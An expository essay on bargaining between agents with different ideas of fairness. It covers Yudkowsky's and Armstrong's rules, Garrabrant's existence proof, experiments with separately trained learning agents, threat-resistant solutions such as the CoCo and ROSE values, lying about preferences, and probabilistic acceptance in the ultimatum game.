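In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a way to refuse exploitation without losing every deal with an agent who honestly disagrees about what is fair. In his example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agents can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements.

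If both agents always defect, they get (8, 8), and if they always cooperate, they get (12, 12). Suppose agent 1 thinks (12, 12) is fair, but agent 2 insists on defecting in one round while agent 1 cooperates in all four. This gives (9, 14), so agent 1 gets more than the 8 it would get if both always defected. Yudkowsky thinks agent 1 should refuse anyway, because otherwise anyone who read its code would offer it only this deal.

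Now suppose agent 2 sincerely thinks (11, 13) is fair. (The numbers are illustrative, since in this game agent 2 can get at most 12⅔ when agent 1 gets 11.) Agent 1 should still refuse (11, 13), because accepting would reward agent 2 for having a skewed idea of fairness. But agent 1 can accept (10, 11). Agent 2 then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with agent 1, so the deal gives nobody a reason to skew their idea of fairness. Agent 2 can accept on the same grounds, because agent 1 gets less than the 11 that agent 2 considers fair. Both do better than the fallback of (8, 8).

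Yudkowsky's rule is therefore to accept less than your fair point only if the other side also does worse than at that point. To apply it, an agent lists outcomes in advance, starting with the one it considers fair. In his example, the list begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so the other side loses half a point for each point the agent loses. If the list becomes too lopsided, the agent stops and falls back on disagreement. The other agent makes a similar list, and they look for an outcome that both lists allow.

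These half-point steps produce (10, 11) in the prisoner's dilemma. Agent 1 gets 2 points less than it thinks fair, so it allows agent 2 one point less than 12. Agent 2 also gets 2 points less than it thinks fair, so it allows agent 1 one point less than 11. If agent 2 had claimed that (10, 14) was fair, the outcome would have been (8, 10), which is one point worse for agent 2.

The rule requires an agent to know what the other agent can get elsewhere. Suppose a seller thinks a buyer's price is too low and sells only half the paperclips the buyer wants at that price. This doesn't penalize the buyer if another seller makes the same offer, because the buyer can get the other half there and pay less in total than the fair price.

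The rule also doesn't specify what is fair. Since utility scales are arbitrary, the equal numbers in (12, 12) don't make it an equal split, and Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has some method for finding a fair point. One commenter proposed the Nash solution as the standard everyone would discover, claiming it was the only reasonable rule unaffected by changes of scale. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also unaffected, so agents could still disagree.

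### How large the penalty should be

In the comments, Armstrong suggested a simpler outcome in which each agent gets what the other thinks is fair for it. In Yudkowsky's example this gives (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). For the agents who disagree about the classic solutions, it gives (2/3, 1/2), which is agent 1's Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff and agent 2's Nash payoff. This is inefficient, because agent 2 could get 2/3 without agent 1 getting less, but it is far better than both getting 0.

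Under Armstrong's rule, an agent can't gain from a self-serving idea of fairness, because its idea determines only what the other agent gets. Another commenter pointed out that Armstrong's rule is Yudkowsky's with a penalty of zero. The table shows what happens in Yudkowsky's example if both agents use the same penalty.

| Penalty for each point an agent falls short of its fair share | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
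|---|---|---|
| 0 (Armstrong's rule) | 11 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.8 | 8 (no deal) | 8 (no deal) |

The main objection to a penalty of zero is that an agent then loses nothing by treating the other badly. Agent 2 gets 12 whether it thinks agent 1 deserves 11 or only 9. The commenter who raised this described "pirates", agents who maximise their own payoff and, between options equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for the other side. A pirate would leave agent 1 barely better off than with no deal, and so might an agent that is slightly spiteful or makes small errors. Even a tiny penalty deters pirates, because unfairness then lowers their own payoff.

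One reply was that agents would have reason to reduce their own penalties. If agent 1 drops its penalty from 0.5 to zero and agent 2 doesn't, the outcome moves from (10, 11) to (10.5, 12), because agent 2 ends up closer to its fair share and so takes less from agent 1. If both keep reducing their penalties, they approach Armstrong's outcome. The commenter who had invented the pirates agreed that this would happen between highly intelligent agents who could fully inspect each other's decision procedures, and called penalties "training wheels" for agents who can't.

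However, penalties also matter if some agents are easy to exploit. Suppose 99 in 100 agents think (12, 12) is fair, and the other will accept 9 while its partner gets 14. Under Armstrong's rule, an agent that claims 14 as its fair share still gets 12 with each of the 99, and gets 14 with the other one. Every agent therefore has a reason to claim 14, but when two agents who claim 14 meet, each gets only 9. With a penalty of 0.5, an agent claiming 14 would get 10.5 instead of 12 with each of the 99, so it would do worse on average than if it claimed 12. Any penalty above about 0.007 is enough to have this effect. If 30 in 100 agents would accept 9, the penalty would have to be above about 0.29.

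A penalty doesn't stop agents from bargaining over their ideas of fairness. Armstrong noted that since his outcome is inefficient, one agent could offer to move its fair point towards the middle if the other did the same. The agent could also threaten to move its fair point further away, and under his rule it would lose nothing by doing so.

Other commenters tried to reduce the waste. One proposed that a third agent receive whatever the other two left unclaimed. The three could take turns in this role, so all would gain from joining. But the third agent could bribe one of the others to disagree, and if a deal needed all three, nobody would be left to collect the remainder. The same commenter suggested accepting unfair offers only some of the time.

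### When some outcome is acceptable to everyone

These rules fail if no outcome is acceptable to both agents. Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, gave a condition that guarantees a mutually acceptable outcome exists. In this version, each player chooses the probabilities of its own actions and has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which it does not consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto efficient among those in everyone's fair set.

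The condition is that whatever the others do, each player must have a response that leaves it feeling unexploited, and this response must not jump as the others gradually change what they do. A prisoner's dilemma shows why this is enough. Each point in a square can represent a pair of strategies, with player 1's probability of cooperating along the bottom and player 2's up the side. Player 1 has an acceptable response at every height, so its responses form an unbroken path from bottom to top. Player 2's form an unbroken path from left to right. The paths must cross, and both players find the outcome at the crossing acceptable.

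Garrabrant's general proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and covers any number of players and actions. It also allows a player to have several acceptable responses, as long as every mixture of them is acceptable too. The outcomes that everyone accepts form a closed and bounded set, so the players can narrow it to the outcomes that are best for player 1, then to those among them that are best for player 2, and so on. The remaining outcomes are Pareto efficient among those that everyone accepts.

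In Garrabrant's examples, a player's payoff amounts to twice the probability that the other player cooperates, minus the probability that the player itself cooperates. Each player gets 1 if both always cooperate and 0 if both always defect. If players feel exploited only when the other gets more, both must cooperate with the same probability for neither to feel exploited. The best such outcome is for both to always cooperate.

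In a second example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it reduces what it will allow the other by 0.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each player u, where

u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u),

so u is about 0.77. Each wanted 0.1 more than the equal split and ends up with 0.23 less. Armstrong's rule would have given them 0.8, so the penalty itself accounts for only a small part of the loss. If one player decided that (1, 1) was fair, with the same penalty, it would get about 0.79 and the other about 0.98. Being reasonable therefore pays slightly even if the other player stays as it is, although the other gains most of the benefit.

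The proof doesn't guarantee that the acceptable outcome is good. Two players who felt exploited whenever they cooperated at all would both accept only mutual defection. A fair set also gives little protection to a player with weak standards. In another of Garrabrant's examples, player 2 is satisfied as long as it cooperates. Player 1 can then do anything from always cooperating to always defecting. All these outcomes are efficient among those both players accept, so the procedure doesn't determine which one they get.

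The players also need a way to coordinate on the outcome. Garrabrant had in mind idealised agents who know one another's action probabilities when choosing their own.

### Agents trained on different norms

Agents built by different people may follow different standards. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), using small AI systems that learned to play games by trial and error. They imagined two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, without first agreeing on what counts as a good outcome. Clifton, a member of the group, had already described the similar problem of agents that start from different beliefs.

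Stastny and colleagues' simplest game has two players who each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get (4, 1), and if both choose S, they get (2, 2). Otherwise they get nothing. A utilitarian would have both choose B, which gives the larger total. An egalitarian would have both choose S, which is better for the worse-off player. A fair coin toss between the two gives an average of (3, 1.5), which is the Nash solution. If the payoffs had been (3, 2) and (2, 3), all impartial standards would have recommended the coin toss. The researchers therefore expected trouble mainly in games where the players' positions differ.

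They used two learning methods that other researchers had designed to produce cooperation. In the first, the agent anticipates how the other player will learn. The second, a form of tit-for-tat, trains the agent to maximise a chosen welfare function, such as the sum of both payoffs, and to punish a partner who departs from this plan.

Agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the asymmetric games, agents did somewhat worse with separately trained partners than with those they had trained with, even when both agents maximised the same welfare function. They did much worse when they maximised different welfare functions.

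One of these games takes place on a grid where coins appear. Both players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Each player can also collect certain other coins alone. Always taking the cooperation coin maximises the players' total gain, but limiting inequality means letting the player who gains less sometimes take a coin of its own without punishment.

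Stastny and colleagues also built agents that could follow either norm. If such an agent finds that its partner is following a different norm, it chooses again at random between the norms it accepts. It punishes only behaviour that fits neither norm. The table shows how well different pairs of tit-for-tat agents did in the coin game. A score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two norms, and 0 means that cooperation failed completely.

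| Player 1's norm | Player 2 maximises the total | Player 2 limits inequality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Limits inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only one of the two mismatched pairs failed. In that pair, player 2 wanted to reduce inequality and player 1 cared only about the total. Presumably player 2 gained less from cooperation coins. When it took extra coins to reduce the inequality, player 1 treated this as cheating and punished it. With the norms reversed, player 2 asked for no extra coins, so player 1 had nothing to punish. In the pair that failed, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 if player 2 became flexible, and to 0.91 if player 1 did instead.

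The disadvantage of flexibility is that an agent that accepts either norm will end up following the norm of a stubborn agent that accepts only its own favourite. In the game with B and S, a flexible player 1 would get 2 with a strict egalitarian, but could have got 4 with a flexible partner if they had settled on B. As in the demand game, each developer would like its own agent to be stubborn and everyone else's to be flexible, but two stubborn agents with different norms get nothing.

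Stastny and colleagues showed that this trade-off limits what any agent can achieve. Suppose player 2 plays its part in an equilibrium that gives (2, 2). By the definition of an equilibrium, player 1 can't get more than 2 against it. If player 1 plays its part in an equilibrium that gives (4, 1), then player 2 likewise can't get more than 1. So if both insist on their own norm, the most they can get is (2, 1). Armstrong's rule would give the same result, since each player gets what the other's norm allows it. They could reach it by both choosing B a third of the time, both choosing S a third of the time, and deliberately failing to match in the remaining third. If a player's policy lets a stubborn opponent get more than this, the player is no longer playing its part in its own equilibrium, and others can exploit it.

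Without special care, the agents may do much worse than (2, 1). Stastny and colleagues proved that two policies can each be ideal by their own norm and still punish each other forever, because each treats the other's behaviour as a violation.

In these small experiments, the players knew each other's rewards, chose from a short list of norms, and switched between them by a rule the experimenters had written by hand. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss which principles to use, such as the axioms behind different bargaining solutions. Later work has also looked for improvements that don't require agents to share a fair point.

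### Fair points and threats

An agent that accepts a common standard of fairness may still try to influence which deal counts as fair under it. The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no deal, so an agent can gain by making that outcome worse for the other side. In many situations the disagreement point is not fixed, because the outcome without a deal depends on what each agent then chooses to do.

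Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai's CoCo value, short for cooperation and competition, applies to any game between two players who can pay each other. The players choose the actions with the largest total payoff, T. To decide who pays whom, they imagine each trying to get as far ahead of the other as possible. If Alice would finish D ahead of Bob, she gets (T + D)/2 and Bob gets (T − D)/2.

For example, suppose Bob runs a workshop next to Alice's house and can do one of three things. The figures are in dollars.

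| Bob's choice | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a quiet machine | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Run a loud machine | −50 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound an alarm all day | −200 | 0 | −200 |

The quiet machine gives the best total, 40. Without the alarm, Bob would win the imaginary contest by running the loud machine, which puts him 110 ahead. Alice's value is then (40 − 110)/2 = −35, so she pays him $35 to run the quiet one. With the alarm, he could get 200 ahead, so she must pay him $80, even though he never sounds it and doesn't want to.

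In 2022 a forum contributor writing as Diffractor criticised the CoCo value in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* because it gives every player a reason to invent nastier threats. If a player invents a way to hurt the other that costs nothing to use, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the inventor can demand $500.

Diffractor traced the problem to an axiom behind the CoCo value, that more options never hurt a player. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can only go straight, so the other driver will swerve. If the first driver gets a steering wheel, the other can reasonably demand that they take turns swerving. The extra option makes the first driver worse off, and Diffractor thinks a good solution should allow this.

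As a partial remedy, Diffractor suggested that the players bargain from an equilibrium, in which each player's fallback is its best response to the other's. If talks failed, Bob would run the loud machine rather than the alarm, because he prefers the machine. The two then split the gain of 30 from switching to the quiet machine equally, so Alice pays $35 whether or not Bob has an alarm. But a game can have many equilibria, and players may disagree about which to use. The fallback can also change abruptly. If the alarm were worth $61 to Bob, slightly more than the loud machine, it would become his fallback and Alice would pay $110.50.

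Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, avoids this jump. In the workshop example, Bob gets the $60 he could have earned by choosing whatever he liked best, and Alice gets the rest of the highest possible total. She therefore pays him $20 for running the quiet machine. An alarm he doesn't enjoy doesn't change this payment, but if the alarm were worth $61 to him, she would pay $21.

When both players have actions to choose from, each works out the most it could get by moving first against an opponent who then simply does what is best for itself, or accepts a payment to do otherwise. Call these amounts S₁ and S₂. Player 1's ROSE value is

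(T + S₁ − S₂)/2,

and player 2's is the same with S₁ and S₂ exchanged. A threat that only hurts player 2 doesn't help player 1. It lowers what player 2 could get on its own, but it lowers the total by the same amount, so player 1 can extract no more than before.

The ROSE value is closely related to the rules for disagreement about fairness. Suppose each player thinks it is fair to get what it would have by moving first. Armstrong's rule then gives player 1 T − S₂ and player 2 T − S₁. If they split the rest of T equally, they reach the ROSE value. The equal split is safe only because S₁ and S₂ are calculated. If players could simply declare what was fair, each would gain half of every extra dollar it claimed, and so would again have an incentive to exaggerate.

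Bob can still profit from actions that hurt Alice, but only in proportion to what he gains from them. If an action is worth an extra $10 to him and costs her $100, he gets $10 more. One commenter thought this was reasonable, since it compensates him for giving up something he wanted. Threats that depend on what the other player does are harder to exclude, because they can look the same as offers of a bonus for good behaviour. Diffractor presented the ROSE value as unfinished for this reason. The value also had to be modified for games with more than two players, and it can give several answers when players can't pay each other.

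Some readers doubted that a bargaining solution should ignore threats that an agent would not want to carry out. One commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* argued that an updateless agent would adopt a policy of sounding the alarm whenever talks fail, and carry it out, if the policy led to better deals. But the policy helps Bob only if Alice gives in, and she won't if she has already adopted a policy of ignoring threats. The outcome may therefore depend on whose policy came first.

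### Lying about one's preferences

An agent can try to get more than its share by accepting the other side's standard of fairness and lying about its own utilities. Kıbrıs's negotiators did this by pretending to be indifferent to risk. Armstrong's *In the Pareto World Liars Prosper* showed that every bargaining rule that is efficient and treats the agents symmetrically sometimes rewards such lies.

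His proof describes two honest situations and a lie in each that makes them look identical. In one situation, the options are (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). Symmetry and efficiency require that honest agents get (0.95, 0.95). Suppose agent 2 claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to it. The efficient outcomes now appear to lie on two lines, one from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and the other from (0.95, 0.4) to (1, 0). Any outcome on the first line, except (0.95, 0.4) itself, is a lottery that gives agent 2 a true utility of either 1 or 0.95, so agent 2 would gain from the lie. To prevent this, the rule must choose an outcome on the second line.

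In the other situation, the options are (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and honest agents get (0.55, 0.55). Suppose agent 1 claims that (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.6 to it and that (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.95. The reported options are the same as before, so the rule must again choose a point on the line that seems to run from (0.95, 0.4) to (1, 0). This line really starts at (0.6, 0.4), so agent 1 gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. Whatever the rule chooses for these reports, one of the two lies benefits the agent who tells it.

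The gain from lying can be small. If disagreement gives (0, 0) and agent 2 lies, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects a lottery whose true value to agent 2 is 30/31, or about 0.97, compared with 0.95 if agent 2 is honest.

In other cases, lying can be much more profitable. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) considers a liar who knows the other agent's preferences. Under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the liar can secure any single option that both agents truly prefer to disagreement by understating the value of the other options until they seem unacceptable to it. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it must also make some further adjustments.

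For example, suppose two flatmates can rent flat A, worth (9, 2) to them, flat B, worth (6, 6), or flat C, worth (2, 9). If they don't agree, both get 0. Either solution would choose flat B. But if the first flatmate falsely says that flats B and C are each worth −100 to her, the Nash solution selects flat A, and she gets 9 instead of 6. Her flatmate gets 2 and may think he got a good deal. If he also lies, saying the same about flats A and B, no flat seems acceptable to both, and they both get 0.

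*Lying in negotiations*, another post by Armstrong, extends the result to all bargaining solutions, so a fairer-sounding rule gives no extra protection. A liar who knows an honest agent's preferences can get any outcome that the solution would choose for some possible partner, by posing as that partner. The choice of solution determines only which outcomes are available this way.

The result is harmless if no outcome in the set is worth lying for. Suppose the flatmates toss a coin and the winner chooses the flat. Neither can gain by lying, because the winner gets the flat she wants. But they live in flat A or flat C with equal probability, so each expects 5.5 instead of the 6 they would both get from flat B. Armstrong suspected that variants of this random dictatorship were the only rules that lying can't exploit, and noted that much of the gain from trade is lost under them.

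He suggested several other defences. An agent could hide its own preferences, since a liar who doesn't know them may claim too much and lose the deal. It could also trade with many partners at once, because it is hard to invent one set of false preferences that exploits them all. A commenter added that people who bargain repeatedly can punish a liar by damaging its reputation. Finally, an agent could inspect the other's code or past behaviour to try to find out what it really wants, and refuse to trade if it can't. Yudkowsky's rule depends on something like this inspection, because an agent must know what a deal is worth to the other side to tell whether that side is doing worse than at the fair point.

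## Accepting unfair offers with some probability: the proposal and its limits, to 2026

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post suggested accepting unfair offers only some of the time, and Yudkowsky later proposed a rule that specifies the probability. Suppose a proposer with $10 to divide offers $4 and would keep $6, while the responder thinks each should get $5. Under the rule, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, and would have done better to offer an equal split.

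### From a reference entry to a novel

Yudkowsky (2016) presented the rule in *Ultimatum Game*, an online reference entry, as an answer to Armstrong's proof that efficient and symmetric bargaining rules sometimes reward lying. If no efficient rule could remove the incentive to lie, he wanted one that gave up as little efficiency as possible. He called the suggestion informal and said that nobody had derived such a solution from the principles of a decision theory.

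He then put the rule into his online novel *planecrash*, where children in an imaginary society learn it by dividing twelve sweets. If one child keeps seven, the other accepts the five with a probability just below 6/7. The teachers insist that refusing is not retaliation, since the offer may have been an honest mistake. The chance of refusal is only high enough that nobody gains by distorting their idea of what is fair.

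Readers of the novel brought the rule back to the forums. Udell (2022), in *Abadarian Trades*, applied it to prices. The post *Probabilistic Negotiation*, whose author one commenter calls Kennedy, recommended publishing the odds of acceptance before the other side makes its offer. Other forum members were linking to the post by May 2023.

### The acceptance curve

Let F be the amount that the responder thinks the proposer should get, and x the amount that the proposer keeps. If x is more than F and the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects px. It could have had F for certain by making a fair offer, so the unfair offer brings it no gain as long as

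p ≤ F/x.

Once an unfair offer has arrived, the responder's expected payoff is p times its share, so it wants p as high as possible. F/x is the highest acceptance rate that gives a calculating proposer no gain from making an unfair offer. At exactly F/x the proposer would be indifferent between the two offers, so the responder accepts slightly less often. The table shows the limit for $10 when the responder thinks an equal split is fair.

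| Proposer keeps | Offer to responder | Highest acceptance rate | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Responder gets by always refusing unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | $4 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | 0 |
| $7 | $3 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | 0 |
| $8 | $2 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | 0 |
| $9 | $1 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | 0 |
| $10 | 0 | 50% | $5.00 | 0 | 0 |

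The same calculation applies to prices. In Udell's example, tutoring is worth $100 to a student, and the tutor would rather have free time than work for $24. If we take $24 as the value of the tutor's time, a sale creates a gain of $76, and a price of $62 gives each of them half. If the tutor asks for $70 instead, the tutor would gain $46, so the student accepts with a probability just below 38/46, or about 83 per cent.

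Random refusal deters unfair offers by destroying value that the two agents could have shared. When the proposer keeps $6, their expected payoffs total only $8.33 of the $10. If the responder could accept the $4 and make the proposer throw away $1, the proposer would still average $5, and the responder would get $4 instead of $3.33. Armstrong's rule, which gives each agent what the other thinks is fair for it, produces the same payoffs. But in the ultimatum game the responder can only accept or reject the whole offer.

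Agents who can agree on a lottery can avoid the extra waste. Tom Shlomi, a commenter on Udell's post, pointed out that they can choose at random among one agent's fair split, the other's fair split and no deal. Suppose they give the proposer's split of $6 and $4 a 50 per cent chance, the equal split a 40 per cent chance and no deal a 10 per cent chance. The proposer then expects $5 and the responder $4, and they lose the money one time in ten instead of one in six.

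*Probabilistic Negotiation* gives two sample curves, both stricter than the limit.

| Proposer keeps | Limit | Steep curve | Gentle curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | 80% | 80% |
| $7 | 71% | 60% | 65% |
| $8 | 63% | 40% | 55% |
| $9 | 56% | 20% | 45% |
| $10 | 50% | 0% | 30% |

On either curve, the proposer's expected payoff falls with each extra dollar it demands. If it demands $9, it can expect $1.80 on the steep curve and $4.05 on the gentle one. According to the post, the gentle curve is better because it destroys less value when an offer is unfair.

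### Comparison with flat refusal

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that the curve can't produce better offers than simply stating that one will refuse anything below half. This is correct if the proposer is selfish, knows the responder's policy and believes the responder will follow it, because such a proposer offers $5 in either case.

The two policies have different results only when an unfair offer arrives anyway, perhaps because the proposer has a different idea of fairness or has made a mistake. Suppose the proposer believes it should get $5.10, ten cents more than the responder considers fair. Under the curve, the responder accepts the remaining $4.90 about 98 per cent of the time, so each side loses on average about 2 per cent of what the offer would have given it. Under flat refusal, each side loses all of it.

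The commenter also thought the curve would tempt optimistic proposers, who would rather take a chance than give in. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a proposer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the responder is bluffing and will accept anything. If it proposes to keep $6, it expects $0.60 under flat refusal and about $5.10 under the most lenient curve, so only flat refusal deters it.

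Yudkowsky's entry describes a similar problem, in which some responders accept unfair offers more often than others and proposers can't tell them apart. If most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70 per cent, a proposer who keeps $7 expects $4.90 from them. But if more than one responder in fourteen accepts $3 with a probability of 90 per cent, the proposer's average rises above $5 and it will offer everyone $3. Responders can prevent this by refusing more often. The gentle curve, for instance, deters unfair offers as long as no more than one responder in six accepts everything.

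Experience may also change an agent's idea of what is fair. The children in the novel are supposed to converge on a shared idea as they play, so that they refuse fewer offers over time. But a proposer who tries to keep $6 today loses almost nothing under the lenient curve, so it gains by persisting if the responder becomes even slightly more willing to regard $6 as fair tomorrow. A responder who meets strangers with skewed ideas of fairness would therefore be safer not to adjust its own.

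### Alternatives and attitudes to risk

The limit F/x assumes that a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. If the proposer would still get d elsewhere, it expects px + (1 − p)d from an unfair offer, so the limit becomes

p ≤ (F − d)/(x − d).

Suppose the proposer has an outside offer worth $2. The agents then gain only $8 by making a deal, and dividing that gain equally gives the proposer $6 and the responder $4. If the proposer tries to keep $7, the responder can accept at most 80 per cent of the time without making the unfair offer profitable. If the responder overlooked the outside offer and accepted with probability 6/7, the proposer would expect about $6.29, which is more than the $6 from a fair offer.

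The responder is worse off if the proposer can make the same offer to somebody else. Suppose two responders each accept $4 five times in six, and the proposer can try the second if the first refuses. A proposer who tries to keep $6 then expects to get $5.83 on average. To deter the proposer, each responder would have to accept no more than 59 per cent of the time, and with an unlimited supply of responders, they would have to refuse every time.

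The responder also needs to know what the money is worth to the proposer. Suppose the proposer is risk-averse and its utility is the square root of its money. A five in six chance of $6 is then worse for it than a certain $5, so the responder can safely accept that offer about 91 per cent of the time. But this gives proposers a reason to pose as risk-averse. A risk-neutral proposer who convinces the responder that it has this utility can demand the whole $10, be accepted 71 per cent of the time and expect $7.07. In Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, under the Nash solution, a negotiator gained instead by appearing less risk-averse than it was.

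In a comment on Udell's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether an agent could exploit a gullible responder by inventing a utility function. Shlomi conceded that this was possible, but thought the rule was no more vulnerable than others. He suggested treating utility as money when everything under discussion has a price. Kokotajlo compared a bargaining rule that works only with honest agents to a legal system that works only if people in power don't abuse it. Shlomi replied that such a legal system would still be better than any that exists.

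### Greedier curves

The derivation works for any value of F. A responder who announced that the proposer's fair share was $1 could accept with a probability just below 1/x, and a selfish proposer would then do best to offer $9. A responder can use the curve to defend any idea of fairness, but it gives no reason to prefer an equal split.

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* therefore asked why a responder who can commit first should settle for half. The commenter suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of one's share of the money. If the responder's share is f, the proposer expects

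10(1 − f)f²,

which is largest at f = 2/3. The proposer keeps $3.33 and offers $6.67, but the responder accepts only four times in nine. The responder therefore expects about $2.96 and the proposer about $1.48, so both do much worse than with an equal split. A higher power than the square would help only slightly. However high the power, the responder expects less than $3.68.

As another commenter noted, the responder could fix this by always accepting $6.67 and refusing lower offers often enough to make them unprofitable. A selfish proposer would then offer $6.67. But the responder is in effect making an unfair offer of its own, so the proposer can use the same defence. In Yudkowsky's entry, a proposer who faces a responder that demands $9 gives it $9 with a probability of at most 55 per cent. The responder then gets less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for half.

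Shlomi gave a further reason for moderation, which applies when the two agents reason alike. If one agent decides to demand $8, this is evidence that the other will too, so each expects only the $2 that the other is prepared to concede. The same reasoning favours an equal split, because two agents who both ask for $5 can both have it. A critic in the same discussion asked why anyone should expect an unfamiliar trading partner to reason as they do.

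### Carrying out the refusal

Suppose the proposer offers $4 and the responder's random draw comes up "refuse". The responder would still get $4 by accepting and nothing by refusing. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives the standard conclusion that a self-interested responder will accept any offer. A responder who wants to use the acceptance curve therefore needs a way to commit to the result of the draw.

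Yudkowsky expects a suitable decision theory to do this without any outside commitment. If the proposer can predict how the responder reasons, how the responder would reply to a $4 offer influences whether the proposer makes one. An updateless responder takes this into account even after the offer has arrived, and follows the policy that leads to the best offers overall. But the argument applies only if the proposer can make that prediction. In the usual experiment, strangers meet once and cannot talk, so the proposer knows neither the curve nor whether the responder will stick to it.

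The proposer may also have committed to its offer in advance. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer who replies that it decided to offer 20 per cent before it knew whom it would meet. The responder can no longer change the offer, so it can either take $2 for certain or follow the curve and expect $1.25.

Whether the curve is still worth following depends on how many proposers are like this. Suppose some always offer $2, while the rest read the responder's policy and choose the whole-dollar offer that is best for them. A responder who accepts everything gets $2 from the first group and $1 from the second. A responder who follows the curve gets an average of $1.25 from the first group and $5 from the second. The curve does better unless more than about 84 per cent of proposers always offer $2. It always does better than refusing every unfair offer, which gets nothing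 from the first group.

But these proportions may change. If many responders accept everything, more proposers will find it profitable to lock in an offer of $2. Defenders of the curve conclude that the responder should follow it regardless of how the offer came about. A proposer who expects this has no reason to commit early, since demanding $8 will bring it slightly less than $5 on average.

DiGiovanni (2023) considers this reasoning incomplete in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He uses the name "Fair Policy" for the advice to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He thinks it solves the bargaining problem only if nearly every agent in high-stakes negotiations adopts it, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to one's own. He finds neither assumption convincing.

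Agents may have to commit before they are very capable, and they may have learned to bargain with different kinds of partner. Even two agents that accept the same decision theory may apply it differently, for example by considering different evidence about each other. The second assumption fails if both sides are equally determined to influence the other. The responder fixes its curve without waiting to see the proposer's demand, because an agent that waits can be exploited. The proposer can reason the same way and fix its demand without looking at the curve.

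Updateless agents face this difficulty too. Updatelessness can keep an agent from making hasty commitments that ignore useful information, but DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents may each choose to ignore the other's demand, because knowing it would weaken its own position. They are then playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, in which each has a reason to dare if it expects the other to yield.

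He also describes how a gentler response to disagreement could make agents less willing to cooperate. In his example, which concerns Yudkowsky's 2013 rule, an AI called Clippy is confident that another, Friendly, will back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to a procedure that makes fighting less likely, Friendly can safely ask for more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined. The acceptance curve could have a similar effect, because a proposer who would have offered $5 to avoid flat refusal risks very little by keeping $6 under the lenient curve.

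DiGiovanni thinks the curve's defenders are too confident, but he still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. He also expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones because more agents accept them.

### When the responder misjudges the pie

So far the responder has known how much there was to divide. Suppose there is only $8, and the proposer offers half, $4. The responder believes there is $10, so it thinks the proposer is keeping $6 and refuses one time in six. Each agent gets $3.33 on average instead of $4, although they agree about what is fair.

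The mistake also changes which offer is best for a selfish proposer. Under the most lenient curve, a proposer that offers y keeps 8 − y if the responder accepts, which happens with probability 5/(10 − y). Its expected payoff is $3.33 from offering $4, $3.75 from offering $2 and $4 from offering nothing, so it does best by offering nothing. Among whole-dollar offers, the proposer would choose $2 under the gentle curve and $4 under the steep curve, so refusing more often gives some protection against this kind of error.

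A responder who knows it may be wrong about the size of the pie may have to refuse some fair offers in order to deter unfair ones. Suppose the pie is $8 or $12 with equal chances, and only the proposer knows which. The average is $10, so the responder might again accept $4 five times in six. But a proposer with $12 could then offer $4, keep $8 and expect $6.67, which is more than the $6 it would get from an equal split. To deter this, the responder must refuse $4 at least one time in four, and lower offers more often still. A proposer with $8 who offers half therefore loses the deal at least a quarter of the time, because the responder can't tell it from a proposer with $12. These refusals destroy an average of at least $1 per deal, or a tenth of the average pie.

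Udell's tutor and student face the same difficulty. A price of $70 is too high if the tutor's time is worth $24, but fair if it is worth $40. If the student always accepted $70 from a tutor who claimed that their time was worth $40, a tutor whose time was worth $24 would make the same claim and gain $46 instead of $38.

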